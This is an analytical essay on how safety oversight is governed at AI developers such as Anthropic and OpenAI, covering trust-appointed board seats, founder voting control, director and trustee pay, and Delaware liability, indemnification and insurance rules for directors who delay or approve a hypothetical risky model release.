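The Class F stock is a single share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of the seven founders therefore control it. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, need the votes of two other founders to do so. Each founder also holds more than 240 million Class A shares, counting some options, which brings the founders' combined voting power above 50.1%. These holdings give them a large financial interest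 in the company's success, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

### The seventh seat

Some descriptions give the trust four of the board's seven directors, while others give it three, plus a seventh whom it can elect only with the consent of the board's nominating committee. The prospectus partly supports both. Its cover states that the Class T directors make up a majority of the board, which means at least four of the seven. But the prospectus also states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them, which leaves room for an exception. Thezvi read the full document and found that the Class T directors are a majority, but that one of their seats is an exception, "trickier" than the others.

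Four seats belong to Class T, and the trust fills three of them freely. It gains a majority only if the trustees and the committee agree on a candidate for the fourth. Otherwise, the trust and the founders have three directors each, and neither side can win a vote without a director from the other.

The membership of the nominating committee therefore matters a great deal, and Daniela Amodei, an executive, is on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to select or recommend board candidates, so she could not serve on this committee at most companies listed there. As a "controlled company", Anthropic is exempt from this rule and from the rule that most directors must be independent, though it must still have an independent audit committee. The reasoning behind the exemption is that a shareholder with most of the votes will decide who sits on the board anyway, so an independent committee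 would achieve little.

That reasoning fits Anthropic badly because, as Reuters reported, the trust's power over the board is what makes Anthropic a controlled company. In an ordinary controlled company, the exemption lets the controlling shareholder put its own people on the committee. At Anthropic, it has let one of the founders help choose a director whose seat belongs to the trust. She does not make the committee's decision alone, and trustees who work closely with the company may welcome her advice. But the trust is meant to act as a check on Anthropic's leaders, and it would be in a stronger position if none of them could help block its fourth director.

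### Counting the votes at Anthropic

Suppose the director who insists on a delay is Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed and who sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove him, because the Class F share does not vote on Class T directors. Public shareholders cannot remove him either, but the trustees can. The trust is meant to have five members, so three could remove him if the trustees decide by majority.

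Those three would have no shares in Anthropic and no revenue target to meet, so Narasimhan's seat is more secure than Kolter's. Kolter's seat depends on people who nearly all help run the business he may have to stop.

A director in one of the other three seats has much less protection. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove such a director without giving a reason, and four founders can direct the Class F share, which outvotes all the other shares combined. The Class F share will end when most of the founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to Reuters. Delaware law allows shareholders to remove directors from such a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Wanting to delay a model would not normally count as cause.

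These counts all concern board seats. The safety and risk committee had only two members in October 2026, and a board can usually change its committees by an ordinary vote. Four of the seven directors could probably remove Narasimhan from the committee without involving the trust, while leaving him on the board. This would also attract much less attention than dismissing him.

The seventh seat also affects whether the trustees can have the chief executive removed. They cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but a majority of the board can. If three trustees controlled four seats, they could fill them with directors who would dismiss him. If the fourth seat needs the nominating committee's consent, the trustees can replace only three directors and would have to persuade somebody else. TIME reported that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried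 investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, the law professor TheWrap consulted, thought it could happen there.

### Overriding the trust

Founders who failed to persuade the trustees to remove Narasimhan could try to change the trust instead. This possibility has been the main criticism of Anthropic's arrangement for years. When Anthropic set up the trust, it included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

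*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the trust's control of the board might therefore mean little. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not tell whether a few investors would be enough. A later addition said that the growing number of seats was encouraging but the worry about investors remained. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported on the company's charter, obtained from the state of Delaware. The charter contained the voting thresholds and nothing alarming, which the follow-up treated as slightly good news. The basic objection still stood, because a body that others can abolish has to consider how far it can go before they do.

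Anthropic defended the failsafe as a precaution, because nobody had run a company this way before. If the design had a serious flaw, it said, the trustees might be the people least willing to fix it. The company also made the required supermajority grow with the trust's power, arguing that experience would reduce the need for changes while the stakes would increase. Israel told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they would not count towards a supermajority.

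The stock-market listing seems to have changed who can use the override. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders would act through the Class F share, so four of them would be enough. The employees would act through Class E, where votes depend almost entirely on how many shares a person has pledged to charity. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock would no longer exist or that someone else would hold it, citing in its filing the need to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Reuters reported that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose in that case.

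The trust still seems to have some power. In the example, the founders cannot remove Narasimhan without winning over two separate groups of people, and the employees with the most votes would be those who had promised to give the most away. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and some would know exactly what the model had done in the failed test. Changing a listed company's charter also takes weeks, so the override could not cut short a seven-day delay.

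The criticism is stronger over a longer period. Suppose the trust's directors delayed several models in a row while competitors launched theirs. Founders and employees, who all own shares or have pledged them to causes they care about, might come to see the trust as the problem. The trustees would know this and might choose more accommodating directors to avoid a confrontation. An override can influence the trust's behaviour this way without anyone voting on it, and outsiders would find the effect very hard to detect.

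There is still a good argument for some override, because a trust that became careless or captured by a faction would otherwise be almost impossible to correct. The trustees choose each other, no voter can remove them, and only the company and certain shareholders can take them to court. It is less clear why the founders should be one of the two groups with this power, since the trust exists partly to restrain them. Anthropic could have required the agreement of a court, a regulator or another body with no stake in the company.

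### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

Most other large developers have no equivalent of the trust or the Foundation. Their shareholders elect the directors, and at three of the four companies here, one or two founders can decide the result.

The *Certificate of Incorporation* of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has holders of Class A and Class B shares elect directors together, with one vote per Class A share and ten per Class B share. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the Class B shares, which has given them slightly more than half of all votes. Voting together, they could remove a director who wanted to delay one of Google's models, even if all other shareholders objected. In 2024 some shareholders proposed adding AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed.

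Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way, with roughly 60% of the votes, so he can remove a director without anyone else's agreement. Such control also makes it easier to ignore warnings from other shareholders. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting investors who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings.

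SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in 2026 under a structure that concentrated power in Elon Musk. The Straits Times contrasted this with Anthropic's plan, which spreads the founders' votes among seven people. If SpaceX's board set up a safety committee, its members would keep their seats only as long as Musk wanted them to.

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Each share has one vote, and directors stand for election every year. The chief executive cannot remove a director, and investors would have to organise a majority to do so. A director is much more likely to leave because the board decides not to renominate them, which requires no public explanation. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees Microsoft's responsible-AI policies, among many other subjects. It reviews policies and does not have the SSC's authority to halt a release.

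Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's structure has something in common with several of these companies. The Class F share does for seven founders what special shares do for Zuckerberg and Musk. The Class T stock is closer to the arrangement at the New York Times, where a family trust elects about 70% of the directors and public shareholders elect the rest. The family's trust has protected the newspaper's independence for decades, but its beneficiaries also own a valuable part of the business, so they have a financial reason to pay attention that Anthropic's trustees lack.

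Meta offers the best precedent for protecting the members of a safety committee, even though Zuckerberg controls the company. Its 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the privacy committee's members, and only a supermajority can dismiss them. California and Delaware could have asked for the same protection for the SSC. They secured fairly detailed commitments on its powers, but let a majority of the Foundation's board decide who sits on it.

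## How safety directors are paid and what they stand to lose

A director who could survive a vote over the failed bioweapons test might still give way because of money. If directors own shares, a launch delay that lowers the share price makes them poorer. If they depend on their fee, they may not want to annoy the people who can end it. Anthropic gives shares to the directors who oversee its launches. It forbids its trustees, who have no vote on a launch, to own any. OpenAI's Foundation directors received cash fees in 2024, but the Foundation owns a stake in the company worth well over $100 billion.

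### Anthropic's directors

Anthropic had no formal pay policy for outside directors until September 2026, when it adopted one to take effect just before its stock-market listing. According to Financial Express, which reported the terms from the prospectus, each outside director gets:

- $100,000 a year in cash;
- $325,000 a year in stock, starting with the 2027 annual meeting;
- another $30,000 a year in cash for chairing a committee.

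Vas Narasimhan chairs the compensation committee, so his pay would come to $455,000 a year, about 70% of it in stock. Financial Express mentioned no fee for ordinary committee members, so he seems to earn nothing extra for serving on the safety and risk committee, unless he chairs it too.

The stock comes as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest, or become the director's, only after certain conditions are met. Financial Express noted that Anthropic's units have vesting conditions but did not specify them. At listed companies, a director's annual grant commonly vests after about a year of service. If Anthropic does the same, a director who resigned over a release shortly before the vesting date could lose the whole $325,000.

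These grants are small compared with the 176,050 shares that Narasimhan, a member of the safety and risk committee, already has. He holds nearly all of them through a company that belongs to him and his wife. Financial Express reported that the company invested $9,999,614 in Anthropic. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range Anthropic set before its listing, his holding was worth about $13 million.

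Chris Liddell, the committee's other member, had 9,410 restricted stock units, worth about $700,000 at the same price. He and his wife had expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares in the listing, according to Financial Express.

Two other outside directors have less direct interests. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director, had the same number of units as Liddell. A donor-advised fund he established, an account for charitable giving, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Hastings couldn't take the fund's money back for himself, but if it bought shares and the price fell, he would have less to give away. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture-capital firm Spark Capital, has no shares in her own name, but Spark's funds do, and venture-capital partners usually take a cut of their funds' profits.

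### Anthropic's trustees

Each trustee receives a fixed $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, gets another $25,000. Under the trust's rules, trustees may not hold shares, and their pay may not depend on what the company does.

The money comes from Anthropic, which paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Fees for all five trustees would have used only about $1.5 million of that. The rest may have paid for staff, lawyers or advisers, or the trust may have kept some of it in reserve. If it paid for staff, the trustees have help that the SSC apparently lacks.

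A fixed fee keeps trustees' pay independent of the share price, but it doesn't necessarily protect them from pressure by the company. If Anthropic could cut the trust's budget after a dispute, it could pressure the trustees without cutting anyone's salary. The reported figures don't show whether Anthropic can cut the budget in this way.

### OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists what each director of the nonprofit earned. The outside directors received nothing from the nonprofit itself. Their fees came from "related organizations", presumably the OpenAI companies that it controls:

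| Outside director | Pay in 2024 | On the SSC at the end of 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Summers | $143,702 | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | $140,000 | Yes |
| Susan Desmond-Hellmann | $140,000 | No |
| Bret Taylor | $140,000 | No |
| Nicole Seligman | $127,500 | Yes |
| Fidji Simo | $127,500 | No |
| Paul Nakasone | $99,030 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | $53,494 | Yes (chair) |

OpenAI does not seem to have paid extra for serving on the SSC that year. D'Angelo earned exactly what Desmond-Hellmann did, and Seligman exactly what Simo did, though only one of each pair was on the committee. Kolter joined the board in August, so his fee works out at roughly $130,000 for a full year, which does not appear to include extra pay for chairing the committee. Nakasone's fee is harder to explain. He joined in June, and his fee implies an annual rate of around $180,000, which might include payment for other work.

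The return lists the same five-hour working week for all eight outside directors, so the figure is probably a rough estimate. If it is about right, a director paid $140,000 earned around $540 an hour, and an SSC member would normally have one afternoon for the failed test before the Monday launch.

OpenAI used to pay outside directors much less consistently. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database of the nonprofit's tax filings, shows that Will Hurd, a former congressman, received $75,000 in 2022, while D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley received nothing. Those three were still unpaid in 2023, when they and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman.

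The tax filings don't show whether any director owns OpenAI shares. Fortune (2024) noted that the 2023 return left out any pay in equity. Because OpenAI's shares are not listed, it does not have to publish its directors' holdings as Anthropic did, and it does not appear to have published them. The 2024 figures also predate the reorganisation, which added duties and put most of the nonprofit's directors on a second board. They therefore don't show what an SSC member earns now, or whether the Foundation or the PBC pays it.

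It would be better if the Foundation paid the directors on the SSC. In 2024 the nonprofit had less than $15 million in assets, so it made some sense for the business to pay them. The Foundation can now afford to pay them itself. If it did, the people who can halt a model's release would no longer take fees from the company that wants to release it.

### What a delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic's board halts the model that failed the bioweapons test and the share price falls by 20%, which would be a large fall for one delay. An outside director who still has three years of grants, worth $975,000 when Anthropic made them, would lose $195,000, while a trustee on a fixed fee would lose nothing. No director can have three years of grants before 2029, because the annual grants start in 2027.

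| Person | Value of shares | Loss if the price falls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic director with three annual grants | $975,000 | $195,000 |
| Narasimhan, on his 2026 holding | $13 million | $2.6 million |
| Liddell, on his 2026 holding | $700,000 | $140,000 |
| Anthropic trustee | None | None |
| OpenAI Foundation director | Not public | Not public |

Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares, The Straits Times reported. The directors who make those decisions would bear some of that loss themselves.

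Shares give a safety director some reason to be careful, because they fall when a release goes badly, but a director who owns them can still stand to gain from a risky release. Suppose a delay is certain to cut the share price by 20%, while a release might destroy the company. A director who cared only about the expected value of their shares would release the model as long as the chance of ruin was below 20%, and would ignore any harm to the public that didn't affect the share price. Probably no director thinks like this, but owning shares is an incentive to.

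How much a potential loss influences a director depends on the person. A loss of $195,000 could be more than a year's salary for a university researcher, but it would hardly matter to Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. He could, however, lose $2.6 million on an investment he chose to make. A pay policy alone would not prevent such an investment, but a ban on owning shares, like the one for trustees, would.

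### What the pay figures leave out

Trustees can't own Anthropic shares, but they can leave the trust to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did so in August 2026, becoming Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Similarly, Fidji Simo, an outside director of OpenAI in 2024, became head of its applications business the following year.

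Nothing suggests that either of them was lenient with the company beforehand. But an executive job can be worth far more than a trustee's fee. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has a salary of $1.25 million and in February 2026 received 1,862,140 restricted stock units, worth about $138 million at $74 a share. Cuéllar may be paid much less, but a trustee who hopes for such a job has an incentive to stay on good terms with management, and the ban on shares doesn't remove that incentive. The trust could require former trustees to wait two or three years before joining the company.

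The seat itself is also worth money. A trustee whom the others declined to re-elect would lose $400,000 a year.

A director's reputation affects their chances of joining other boards. Yermack (2004), in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, estimated that outside directors at Fortune 500 companies gained about 11 cents for every $1,000 rise in the company's value, or $110,000 for a rise of $1 billion. The estimate includes their pay, their chances of keeping the seat and their chances of gaining others. So even a director paid entirely in cash usually gains when the company does well. A safety director might be an exception if other boards valued a record of stopping dangerous products, but Yermack's estimate does not cover that kind of reputation.

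The pressure of friendship is harder to measure in money, but the sums a director's colleagues could lose give some idea of it. Dario and Daniela Amodei sit on the board with Narasimhan, and a 20% fall in the company's value would cost each of the Amodeis around $3.5 billion. They have pledged most of their wealth to charity, but a director would still find it uncomfortable to ask them to accept that loss, especially over a problem found in testing that the managers think they have already fixed.

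### Shares, fixed fees or no pay

A safety director can fail by keeping quiet to protect their wealth or by not putting in enough time. Pay that prevents one failure may encourage the other. Research on ordinary boards provides some evidence about both, mostly from audit committees, which check a company's accounts. Like a safety committee, an audit committee sometimes has to insist on reporting bad news that managers and shareholders would rather not hear.

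*Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2008) compared 153 companies that had to correct their published accounts with 153 similar companies that did not. Companies that gave their audit committees more stock options were more likely to have made a correction. An option gains value when the share price rises, so the members had a reason to accept flattering accounts. But the comparison can't establish that the options caused the errors, since a company chasing fast growth might both pay in options and be careless with its accounts.

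In an experiment by Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?*, students played audit committee members in a simulated market. Those whose pay depended on current shareholders' gains preferred reports that made the company look too good, while those paid according to future shareholders' gains preferred reports that made it look too bad. Students with no stock-based pay were the most objective. Students playing for small sums differ greatly from real directors, but the result fits what one would expect of a safety director who owns shares.

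Paying directors in shares may well make them more attentive, which is the usual argument for it, but they will focus most on whatever moves the share price. A failed test that nobody outside the company knows about doesn't move the price until the director speaks up. Requiring directors to hold their shares for many years would help somewhat, because they would then lose money if a later disaster damaged the company.

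A trustee on a fixed fee has nothing to gain from a quick launch, but gets the same $400,000 for a careful year's work as for a lazy one. Small payments tied to effort seem to help, even when directors are well-off. Adams and Ferreira (2008), in *Do Directors Perform for Pay?*, studied board attendance at many listed American companies. Directors were less likely to have poor attendance when the fee for each meeting was higher, even though the fee averaged only about $1,000. Attendance is a crude measure of effort, since a director can sit through a meeting without having read the test results.

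An unpaid director has no fee to lose. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were unpaid when they voted to dismiss Altman while OpenAI was growing very quickly. We can't tell from one case whether the lack of pay made them bolder, and D'Angelo had a business interest in the company through Quora. But few people can work even five hours a week for nothing unless they are wealthy or have an indulgent employer, and five hours is not much time to oversee a company that releases several models a year. A board that relied on volunteers might find its members hard to reach.

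A fixed fee looks like the best of these for a safety director, provided it pays for a substantial amount of the director's time and comes with a ban on shares. A single long term would be better than short renewable ones, because the director would not need anyone's approval to keep the fee. Anthropic's trustees come closest to this arrangement, apart from their one-year terms. But they are the safety directors furthest from a launch decision. Anthropic pays the two people on its safety and risk committee mostly in stock.

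### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and warrant

OpenAI's largest financial incentive belongs to the Foundation, so paying every SSC member a fixed fee would not remove it. At the end of 2025 the Foundation had $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI's business and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those rights are probably the warrant tied to a tenfold rise in the share value.

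If a halted release cut the value of its equity by 20%, the Foundation would lose about $28 billion on paper. That is more than the $25 billion it has pledged to health and AI resilience, a programme that includes making models safer, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The loss would also be nearly 700 times the $41 million the Foundation gave away in 2025.

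The warrant adds a financial incentive to take risks. Suppose OpenAI can choose between a cautious strategy that is certain to triple its share value over 15 years and a fast one that has a 30% chance of raising it tenfold and a 70% chance of reducing it to nothing. The Foundation's existing shares are worth three times as much in expectation under either strategy. But the warrant pays out only if the fast strategy succeeds, so a Foundation that cared only about money would choose that strategy even though it would probably destroy the company.

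The warrant is likely to have little effect on any one release. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, which a successful company might achieve without any reckless launches, and holding back one model for a month would barely change the odds of reaching it. The warrant matters more for decisions about OpenAI's general pace, such as how long to test every future model.

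OpenAI presents the Foundation's equity stake as an advantage, describing it on its website as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, has argued that the company's commercial success increases its charitable impact, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That is a reasonable argument about grants, but the financial link it relies on is also the incentive that worries the critics.

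The stronger reply is that SSC members may consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, so the share price should not influence those decisions. Not For Private Gain, which had criticised the warrant, acknowledged in September 2026 that there was limited evidence of real oversight, chiefly Kolter's testimony that the committee had delayed releases. The stake evidently hasn't made delays impossible, but two delays don't tell us much about its influence unless we know how many other releases the committee considered stopping.

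The mission-only rule plainly excludes the profits of Microsoft and other investors. But the Foundation spends its money on the mission, so a director could still argue for a launch on the grounds that it would help fund the Foundation's grants.

The Foundation could weaken the incentive by selling some of its shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, also wants it to diversify, but because its assets could shrink if AI valuations fall. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares, but each ordinary share it sold would make it a little easier for investors to remove a PBC director. The warrant is the part of the Foundation's wealth that most rewards taking risks, and giving it up would not have that drawback, since a warrant normally carries no votes until its holder converts it into shares.

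## Lawsuits, indemnification and insurance

In theory, the largest sum a safety director could lose is a court judgment. People hurt by a model would normally sue the company, because directors aren't personally liable for a company's products unless they took part in the wrongdoing. Investors could sue the directors if the company misled investors about the model. Shareholders could also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf and any money they win goes to the company. Most of the law on what directors must do about safety comes from these suits.

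### The oversight duty

Delaware's oversight duty requires directors to set up a way to hear about serious problems and to act on the warnings they receive. It began with *In re Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health-care company that paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try to ensure a reporting system exists, but that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable. He thought Caremark's board had probably done enough, and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing.

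The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system at all or consciously ignore the one they have. Either way, they are liable only if they know they are failing to do their job. The bank's directors won because they had a working compliance programme, even though employees had not followed it. The court also classed a breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness, which greatly affects who pays.

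Shareholders almost never won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Inspectors and the company's own tests had found problems for years. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Leo Strine, the judge in the *Oracle* case and by then Delaware's chief justice, let the suit go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

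Two years later a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. Managers told the directors about safety when they chose to, and mostly discussed its effect on the business. After the first crash the board treated reports about the 737 MAX as a public-relations problem and let the aircraft keep flying. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid in full. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety.

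AI developers sell little besides their models, so a court could well consider model safety mission critical for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees, which makes it hard to argue that they have no reporting system. Their directors would be more at risk if they received a warning and did nothing.

Even then, it is hard to hold directors liable. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. A board committee had received a briefing on cybersecurity and never reported on it to the full board, which did not discuss the subject for 26 months. The court still dismissed the case. It found poor oversight but no bad faith, partly because the directors had not let the company break any law on cybersecurity.

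That distinction matters for AI because releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal. But a California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a launch that ignored its developer's framework would be closer to *Marchand* than to *SolarWinds*.

### Exculpation and the public-benefit protection

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company's charter exempt its directors from paying damages for carelessness. The legislature passed it after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which a court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. Nearly every large Delaware company now has such a clause, which allows a judge to dismiss a case against a director early if the complaint alleges only carelessness.

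Exculpation does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowingly breaking the law or taking an improper personal benefit. It therefore does not cover a breach of the oversight duty, which *Stone* classed as disloyalty. It also covers only claims for money by the company or its shareholders. It does not block claims by investors under federal securities law or by injured members of the public.

Section 365 of the same law gives directors of a PBC additional protection. When they balance profit against the public benefit, they satisfy their duties if the decision is informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgement could approve it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director conflicted for this purpose. If a director has no conflict, failing to strike the right balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, so exculpation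 and indemnification can still apply.

Section 365 also prevents the public from suing directors for neglecting its interests. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance public and shareholder interests, and section 367 requires them to hold 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported for Anthropic's listing, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply. Many investors could meet it, but they are unlikely to sue directors for giving the public's interests too little weight.

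### Indemnification

Exculpation can end a claim against a director, but it doesn't cover the cost of defending it. Section 145 lets a company pay a director's legal costs, and requires it to pay them if the director wins. The company can also advance the money during the case, provided the director promises to repay it if found not to be entitled to it. Most large companies guarantee these payments by contract, because a director who has fallen out with the board can't rely on its goodwill.

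What else the company may pay depends on who is suing:

| Cost | Derivative suit | Suit by an investor or injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees | Company, but if the director is held liable, only with a court's approval | Company, if the director acted in good faith |
| Settlement | Insurer or director | Company, if the director acted in good faith |
| Judgment | Insurer or director | Company, if the director acted in good faith |

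The company can't pay a derivative settlement for its directors because the money would go back to the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share offerings, also considers it against public policy for a company to indemnify directors for false statements in an offering. After Anthropic's listing, this second limit matters more to its directors than to OpenAI's, as long as OpenAI has no listed shares.

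A safety director who loses their seat after a dispute should check when the company can withdraw its promise of indemnification. In *Schoon v. Troy Corp.* (2008), a board changed its bylaws to stop advancing legal costs to former directors and then sued one of them, and the court upheld the change. Delaware's legislature changed the law the next year, so a company can no longer remove a right to indemnification or advancement after the events in dispute unless its rules at the time of those events allowed it to.

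### Insurance

Side A of a directors and officers (D&O) insurance policy covers directors directly when the company is bankrupt, refuses to pay or isn't allowed to. This coverage includes derivative settlements like Boeing's.

Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but in most of them the exclusion applies only after a final judgment. Directors and insurers both have a strong reason to settle before a judge decides whether anyone acted in bad faith. Many policies also exclude claims by the company against its own directors, which could leave a safety director without cover if the company sued them for disclosing confidential test results. Legal fees usually count towards the policy limit, so if lawyers spend $20 million of a $150 million policy, $130 million is left for a settlement.

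Outside directors who are sued rarely pay anything themselves. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, searched for cases over the previous 25 years in which outside directors of listed American companies had paid with their own money, and found only about a dozen. In the best-known cases, former Enron directors paid about $13 million and former WorldCom directors about $25 million after the companies collapsed.

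An AI disaster might be an exception. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also told investors that it might be unable to insure some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all. These warnings are about the company's insurance in general, but its directors depend on the same market. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that directors and officers (D&O) insurance costs were rising and that Anthropic's insurance had not covered all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

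Insurers are also excluding generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 of these exclusions in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The exclusions don't apply to D and O insurance, but they could still affect directors. If a company has to pay injured people out of its own funds, it has less money to indemnify directors, and shareholders have larger losses to sue over. National Law Review advised policyholders to check their D and O policies for new AI exclusions as well.

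A safety director should find out the limit of the Side A policy, how many people share it, and whether it excludes claims related to AI. If every executive shares the policy, their legal fees could use up most of the limit before the director needs it.

Anthropic's prospectus gives much more detail on what insurance might not cover than on what protection any one director could count on. A listed Delaware company normally signs an indemnification agreement with each director, and it would be surprising if Anthropic didn't. But such an agreement protects a director only as far as the company can pay, and the catastrophe described in the prospectus could exhaust its funds.

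### Two warnings and no discussion

Suppose the safety committee at a PBC like Anthropic receives two written warnings about the failed bioweapons test, one on Tuesday and one on Friday. Its minutes record no discussion of either. The company releases the model the following Monday, and two months later someone uses it in an attack that kills several people. The company pays large settlements to the victims' families, and its share price collapses.

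The shareholders need evidence first. Delaware lets them inspect board records, but mostly just formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The 2025 statute that made it harder to challenge a director's independence also narrowed this right, so shareholders might not be able to get a warning sent by email. If a committee kept no minutes, a court can order the company to hand over the nearest equivalent. A regulator's investigation or a news story might also reveal the warnings.

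The shareholders must then show that at least half the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. On a board of seven that means four directors, and only two sit on the committee. They would probably have to show that the managers on the board also knew of the warnings, or that other directors were too close to the people who did. This step was easier in *Marchand* and the Boeing case because the whole board had neglected safety. Assigning safety to a small committee may therefore make it harder to hold anyone liable.

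If the suit survives, the committee members will argue that they were careless at most, so exculpation should end the case. The shareholders will reply that two people who read two warnings about a biological weapon and did nothing must have known they were neglecting their duty. A judge might agree, especially if the launch violated the company's published safety framework. But if the members can show that they called the managers and believed the fix would work, the shareholders will struggle to prove bad faith.

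Section 365 would probably not help, because it protects informed decisions and the committee made no decision. The company would advance the two members' legal fees but couldn't pay a settlement, so the insurer would pay it. The members would most likely lose their reputations but no money, since they would pay only if the policy ran out, an exclusion applied, or the case went to a final judgment against them.

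### A delay that investors dislike

Now suppose the committee meets after the first warning, reads the test results, questions the managers and persuades the board to delay the launch by two months. A competitor launches first, the share price falls 20%, and an investor sues the directors for the loss.

The directors are in a much stronger position. They made an informed decision, and any shares they own fell in price along with everyone else's, so it's hard to accuse them of acting for personal gain. Section 365 protects them even if a court would have struck a different balance. Exculpation would remove a claim that they misread the test. Judges rarely second-guess an honest business decision, even at an ordinary company. If the directors win, the company must pay their legal costs.

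The investor might do better with a securities claim that the company misled investors by promising a launch date while hiding the failed test. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's prospectus warns that pursuing the company's public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning should help the company's defense, but a general warning does not excuse a false statement about a particular model. The directors should make sure that the company corrects any launch date it has announced.

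The same committee would have been nearly as safe from a lawsuit if it had met, accepted the managers' fix and approved the launch, even if people later died. Directors who make an honest, informed decision are not acting in bad faith, so the law protects them even if the decision turns out to be wrong.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, not shareholders' finances or "any other interest". Paragraph 8 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the PBC's charter to include this rule, which covers everything the members of the SSC do in that role. Delaware demanded the same rule, and its summary (Delaware News, 2025) mentions safety and security issues related to both the enterprise and OpenAI's technology.

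The rule makes a delay even easier to defend. An investor in OpenAI who sued over lost profits would be faulting the directors for ignoring something the charter forbids them to consider. The investor might reply that Delaware law requires every PBC to balance profit and public benefit, whatever its charter says. The memorandum relies on section 141(a), which lets a charter change how a board runs the company. Delaware's courts do not appear to have settled whether that section lets a charter remove the balancing requirement, but section 365 would probably protect the directors either way.

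It also makes a reckless launch harder to defend. A director of OpenAI's PBC who approved the model to meet a sales target would violate the charter, and doing so knowingly could be bad faith, which exculpation doesn't cover. Directors could avoid the problem by describing the launch as good for the mission, which is broad enough to support many arguments.

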